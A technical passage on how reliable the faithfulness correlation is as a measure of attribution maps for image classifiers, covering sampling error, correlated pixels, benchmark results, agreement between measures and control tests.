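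## Testing whether the measured correlation is reliable

A researcher who removes random sets of features tests only a few of the possible sets, so r is an estimate. With 20 random sets, a useless attribution map can have an r of 0.4 by chance.

### Sampling error

Suppose the true r, over all sets of the chosen size, is 0. Fisher's transformation, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, gives the range in which 95 percent of measured values should fall. For 20 random sets:

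1. Convert r to z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), because the errors of z follow a nearly normal distribution. An r of 0 gives a z of 0.
2. With k sets, the standard error of z is 1/√(k − 3). Here it is 1/√17 = 0.243.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which covers 95 percent of a normal distribution. This gives a z of ±0.475.
4. Convert back to r, which gives ±0.44.

The same steps give a range for the true r when the measured value is not zero:

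| Random sets | Measured r if the true r is 0 | True r if the measured r is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.44 to 0.44 | 0.07 to 0.77 |
| 100 | −0.20 to 0.20 | 0.34 to 0.63 |
| 1,000 | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

These ranges assume that both lists roughly follow a normal distribution. If one or two removals have much larger effects than the rest, the real uncertainty can be greater. A bootstrap avoids this assumption by drawing k pairs of scores from the measured ones, with repeats allowed, recomputing r, doing this a thousand times, and taking the middle 95 percent of the results. It still can't account for a rare large effect that none of the sampled sets included.

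Averaging r over many images makes the mean more precise, but it doesn't make the r for any single image more precise. With 20 sets and a true r of 0, the standard deviation of r is 1/√19, or 0.23, and each image's r is uncertain by ±0.44. Over 1,000 independent images, the standard error of the mean is 0.23/√1,000, or about 0.007.

A method can be clearly better on average and still score lower on almost half the images. Suppose method A's true r is 0.05 higher than method B's on every image, both values are close to zero, and their errors are independent. A then gets the higher score on only about 56 percent of images with 20 sets per image, and on 64 percent with 100 sets. Over 1,000 images, A's average lead is about five standard errors even with 20 sets per image.

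With a fixed number of forward passes, testing more images is better for comparing methods, because images also differ from one another, while testing more sets per image is better for judging one particular map. For example, testing 1,000 images with 20 sets each takes as many removals as testing 200 images with 100 sets each, and gives about the same sampling error in the mean.

### Why the features of one map are not independent samples

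The formula above treats each pair of scores as an independent draw. That is reasonable for random sets of features, but not for individual features of one image, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar attribution scores and similar ablation scores.

Class activation maps are an extreme case. Many networks produce them on a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and software then enlarges the grid to 224 by 224 pixels. Suppose the ablation scores were also the same throughout each cell. The correlation over all pixels would use 50,176 pairs, but only 49 of them would carry separate information. An r of 0.05 would then have a p-value of about 10⁻²⁹ if the researcher counted pixels, and about 0.7 if the researcher counted cells. (The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this far from zero if the true value were zero.)

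Published p-values can be far too small when they count every pixel, word or component as an independent sample. Pooling features from several inputs causes the same problem, because features from one input share that input's scale. It is safer to compute one r per input and treat the inputs as the sample, or to bootstrap by resampling whole inputs.

If a researcher has removed each feature of an input in turn, r has no sampling error for that input, because no features are left to sample. Researchers can also avoid sampling error when they remove pairs of columns from a small table. Four columns form only six pairs, so testing all six is better than drawing 100 random pairs, most of which would be repeats.

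### Why r is often near zero on images

The Quantus default of 224 pixels per set is only 0.4 percent of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph.

Suppose the object covers 18 percent of the photograph, or about 9,000 pixels, and the network relies on all of them equally. A random set of 224 pixels contains 40 object pixels on average, and 95 percent of sets contain between 29 and 52. These sets remove between 0.3 and 0.6 percent of the object, so even a perfect attribution map can only predict the effect of that small difference.

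Removing a random set of pixels leaves a speckled pattern that also changes the output. If this extra variation has ten times the standard deviation of the effect that the map predicts, and is unrelated to it, even a perfect map has a true r of only 1/√(1 + 10²), or about 0.10. Using more random sets makes the estimate of r more precise but doesn't raise the true value.

Removing larger sets of pixels, or sets of neighbouring pixels, can make the correlation more reliable. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of Sensitivity-n that divides each image into segments (about 100 in a related test) and removes random sets of segments instead of pixels. This version and the original were each run 100 times on the same 256 images, with new random sets every time. On the three datasets with large photographs, the segment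 version's scores varied much less between runs, relative to their size. The advantage was smaller on small images.

Segments also suit coarse maps better than single pixels do. *NObSP* (2026) removes regions when evaluating class activation maps, because single pixels are much finer than the detail in these maps.

### A benchmark of 13 methods on eight networks

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues published a benchmark in which the faithfulness correlation hardly separated the methods. They applied 13 attribution methods to eight image classifiers (one convolutional network and seven transformers or related designs). Two methods worked on only one network, which left 90 combinations of method and network. For each combination, they averaged r over the same 1,000 photographs.

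They removed 224 pixels at a time but used only 20 random sets per image, instead of the default 100, to save computing time. Before the comparison, they took the absolute value of every attribution score, which disadvantages signed methods. They also applied min-max scaling, which is harmless here because the set size is fixed.

The 90 averages ranged from −0.072, for SmoothGrad on the transformer MaxViT, to 0.085, for Grad-CAM++ (a class activation method) on EfficientViT-B1. Within a combination, the scores of individual images had a standard deviation of about 0.22 to 0.25. With 20 sets, chance alone would give a standard deviation of 0.23, so almost all of the variation between images could be sampling error.

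To compare the methods, they ranked 11 of them within each network and used a Friedman test, which checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. They did this for five measures and corrected the p-values for having run five tests:

| Measure | What it checks | p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness | How concentrated the map is | less than 0.0001 | less than 0.0001 |
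| Max-sensitivity | How much the map changes when the input changes slightly | less than 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Pointing game | Whether the highest score falls within a box around the object | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| Faithfulness estimate | r when removing 448 pixels at a time | 0.011 | 0.055 |
| Faithfulness correlation | r when removing random sets of 224 pixels | 0.57 | 1.00 |

The faithfulness estimate gave larger values, from −0.328 to 0.307, but they were inconsistent. Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on the convolutional network and −0.093 on MaxViT.

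More than half of the 90 average faithfulness correlations are further from zero than 0.0145, a limit that chance alone should exceed only one time in twenty. The highest average, 0.085, is more than 11 standard errors from zero, since the standard error of an average over 1,000 independent images is about 0.007. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the correlation behaves like noise because every average lies within one standard deviation of zero, but that standard deviation measures how much the correlation varies between single images.

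One possible explanation is that the methods do differ slightly, but in different directions on different networks. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.085 on EfficientViT-B1 but −0.041 on PVT-v2, another transformer, and a test of average ranks over eight networks can barely detect differences that change sign. The other is that the images are not independent. The benchmark used a single random seed, and if that seed produced the same 20 sets of pixels for every photograph, some of the random error would be shared across photographs and would not average out. A second run with another seed would help decide between these explanations.

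A p-value of 0.57 means the data give no evidence of a consistent order among the methods, but it also doesn't show that they are equally good, especially with only eight networks. The stronger conclusion, that the score from one photograph is useless at these settings, holds under either explanation.

Nishankar and colleagues limit their claim to sets of 224 pixels and 20 removals per image. They leave other settings and repeated runs with different random seeds to later work, and suggest replacing removed pixels with values that keep the image closer to real photographs. Their benchmark is therefore a good reason not to rely on the settings they tested, but it is weak evidence against the correlation itself.

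### Do images agree on which method is best?

Tomsett and colleagues had raised similar doubts in 2019. They borrowed a test that psychologists use to check whether different examiners rank the same people in the same order. They treated each image as an examiner and ranked the attribution methods by their r on that image.

Krippendorff's alpha measures the agreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

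It is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. With many images and no ties, it nearly equals the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from each pair of images. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable.

For the correlation over single pixels, alpha was between 0.04 and 0.18, depending on the replacement value and on whether the methods included the edge detector. With the mean colour as replacement, alpha was 0.18 with the edge detector and 0.04 without it, so most of the slight agreement came from ranking the edge detector low. That low ranking counts in the measure's favour, because an edge detector's output does not depend on the network. Deletion tests were more consistent, but their highest alpha was only 0.48.

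Some of this inconsistency must be sampling error. Tomsett and colleagues removed 100 pixels per image, so each r is uncertain by about ±0.20, and every method's average r was close to zero. Even if one method were slightly better on every image, the rankings from image to image would look almost random. Their test is therefore a stronger reason to distrust rankings for single images than to distrust averages.

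The researchers also checked whether different measures agree. Across images, the Spearman correlation between a map's r and its deletion score was between 0.00 and 0.34, depending on the attribution method. The correlation with a second deletion test, which removes the least relevant pixels first, was between −0.22 and −0.09. A lower score is better on the second test, so these negative values show weak agreement, though the researchers present them as another sign of inconsistency. All these results come from one network and one dataset, and the researchers say other models could give different results.

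Gevaert and colleagues later repeated the analysis on eight image datasets, with more attribution methods and more measures, including Sensitivity-n and infidelity. Alpha was again low for most measures. It was generally highest on the simplest images, such as handwritten digits, but didn't fall steadily as images got larger. On large photographs, removing segments gave Sensitivity-n a higher alpha. Most pairs of measures again had low correlations.

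Versions of the same deletion or insertion test with different replacement values (baselines) agreed much better, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.92 on ImageNet. These correlations compare the scores of different images for one method at a time, so they are consistent with Picard and colleagues' finding that the baseline changes the ranking of methods under deletion. Two baselines can agree on which images a method explains well and still disagree on which method is best.

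Agreement between images can be higher with other measures. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) applied the same test to measures that remove nothing from the image. These measures combine four photographs into one picture and check whether the scores for a class fall on the photographs of that class. On ImageNet, alpha was between 0.49 and 0.85. It was usually higher for a ResNet-50 than for a smaller network, so agreement depends on the model as well as the measure.

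A measure can be consistent without being correct. Fresz and colleagues note that a map with a single relevant pixel could get a perfect score on their measures without helping anyone. Shanklin and colleagues make the general point that a reliable measure may still test the wrong requirement.

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tried to test directly whether fidelity measures are correct. They trained decision trees on pictures of simple shapes and treated the pixels that a tree checked to make a prediction as the perfect explanation. They computed four measures, including the faithfulness correlation and the faithfulness estimate. Even the best measure was 30 percent away from the value they expected for a perfect explanation, and they concluded that none was reliable enough for real use.

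This conclusion is stronger than a correlation can support. The attribution scores weighted each pixel by how well it had separated the training examples, which is not the same as its effect on one prediction. Pixels in a tree also interact, so the highest achievable r may be well below 1. Sarpong and Commey conclude more modestly that, because measures disagree, researchers should use several and report where they differ.

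### Five control tests

The first control replaces the attribution map with a random score for each feature and computes r with the same ablation scores, which takes no extra forward passes. The average r over many random maps should be close to zero. If it is not, something other than the map is producing the correlation, such as differences in the number of features ablated together. If the real map's r falls within the range of the random maps' values, there is no evidence that the map is better than chance.

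An edge detector is a stricter control for images, because its map depends on the picture but not on the network. Another useful control is a map made for a different photograph. If it gives as high an r as the real map, the correlation may reflect only that important objects tend to be near the centre.

For the second control, the researcher randomises the network's weights, computes a new map and compares it with the ablation scores of the *original* network. The correlation should fall to about zero. If it hardly changes, the map does not depend on what the network has learned, even if the original r was high. Adebayo and colleagues' test instead compares the maps from before and after randomisation directly. Gevaert and colleagues counted a method as failing if the rank correlation between these maps was above 0.2 in absolute value. Guided backpropagation failed on all eight datasets.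 XRAI, which scores regions of an image, passed on handwritten digits but failed on other datasets, so passing once does not guarantee passing with other data or models. Passing also proves little, because a map of pure noise passes.

The third control is to repeat the measurement with new random sets. If the scores of individual images change greatly, the researcher needs more sets before judging any single map. If the average changes by more than expected from its standard error, the images may not be independent. The correlation between the images' scores in the two runs estimates how much of the variation between images is real. In the 2026 benchmark, this correlation would probably be close to zero, because chance explains almost all of that variation.

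Next comes a sweep over set sizes and baselines. Four results are worth distinguishing:

- If the same method comes first throughout, the ranking does not depend on one arbitrary setting.
- If r is near zero for small sets but clearly positive for larger ones, the small removals probably had too little effect to measure.
- If r stays near zero for every set size and baseline, while some other map gets a clearly higher value, the map is probably poor.
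- If the winner changes, the researcher should choose the setting that matches the use of the explanation and report the others as well.

Choosing the setting with the highest r after seeing the results would exaggerate the map's quality. Researchers who want to tune the settings should do so on separate inputs.

The last control is a scatter plot of the predicted and measured effects. It can reveal extreme points, a curved relationship, or separate clusters. Its vertical axis also shows the size of the measured effects. If the logit is 12 and no removal changes it by more than 0.01, r describes tiny fluctuations, and the removed sets are probably too small. The random map control cannot detect this problem, because even tiny fluctuations can follow a straight line.

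### Constant maps

Constant maps, for which r is undefined, can be common. When Nishankar and colleagues tested Grad-CAM++ on 100 images, it produced constant maps for 78 images on MaxViT, 12 on the standard vision transformer, and none on the convolutional network.

How constant maps are handled can change which method scores higher. Suppose a method gives constant maps, for which r is undefined, on 78 of 100 images and has an average r of 0.5 on the other 22. Leaving out the undefined values gives an average of 0.5, which doesn't reflect how often the method fails. Counting them as zero lowers the average to 0.11, but treats missing values as measurements. It is better to report the number of constant maps separately and compare methods on the images for which all of them have a defined r.

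The researcher should also find out why the map is constant. Clipping or rounding may have set all its scores to zero, or the method may not suit the network. But a constant map can also be correct. If a model adds up four features that all equal 1, every single-feature ablation score is 1, so a map that scores each feature 1 is exactly right. Its r is still undefined, although its infidelity is 0, the best possible value.

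In that example the ablation scores are constant too, which makes r undefined for every map. Ablation scores are also constant when no removal changes the output, because the probability stays at 1 or the baseline matches the background. Using the logit instead of the probability, or a different baseline, may then help. Adding a small random number to the scores to make r computable would produce an r that reflects only the added noise.
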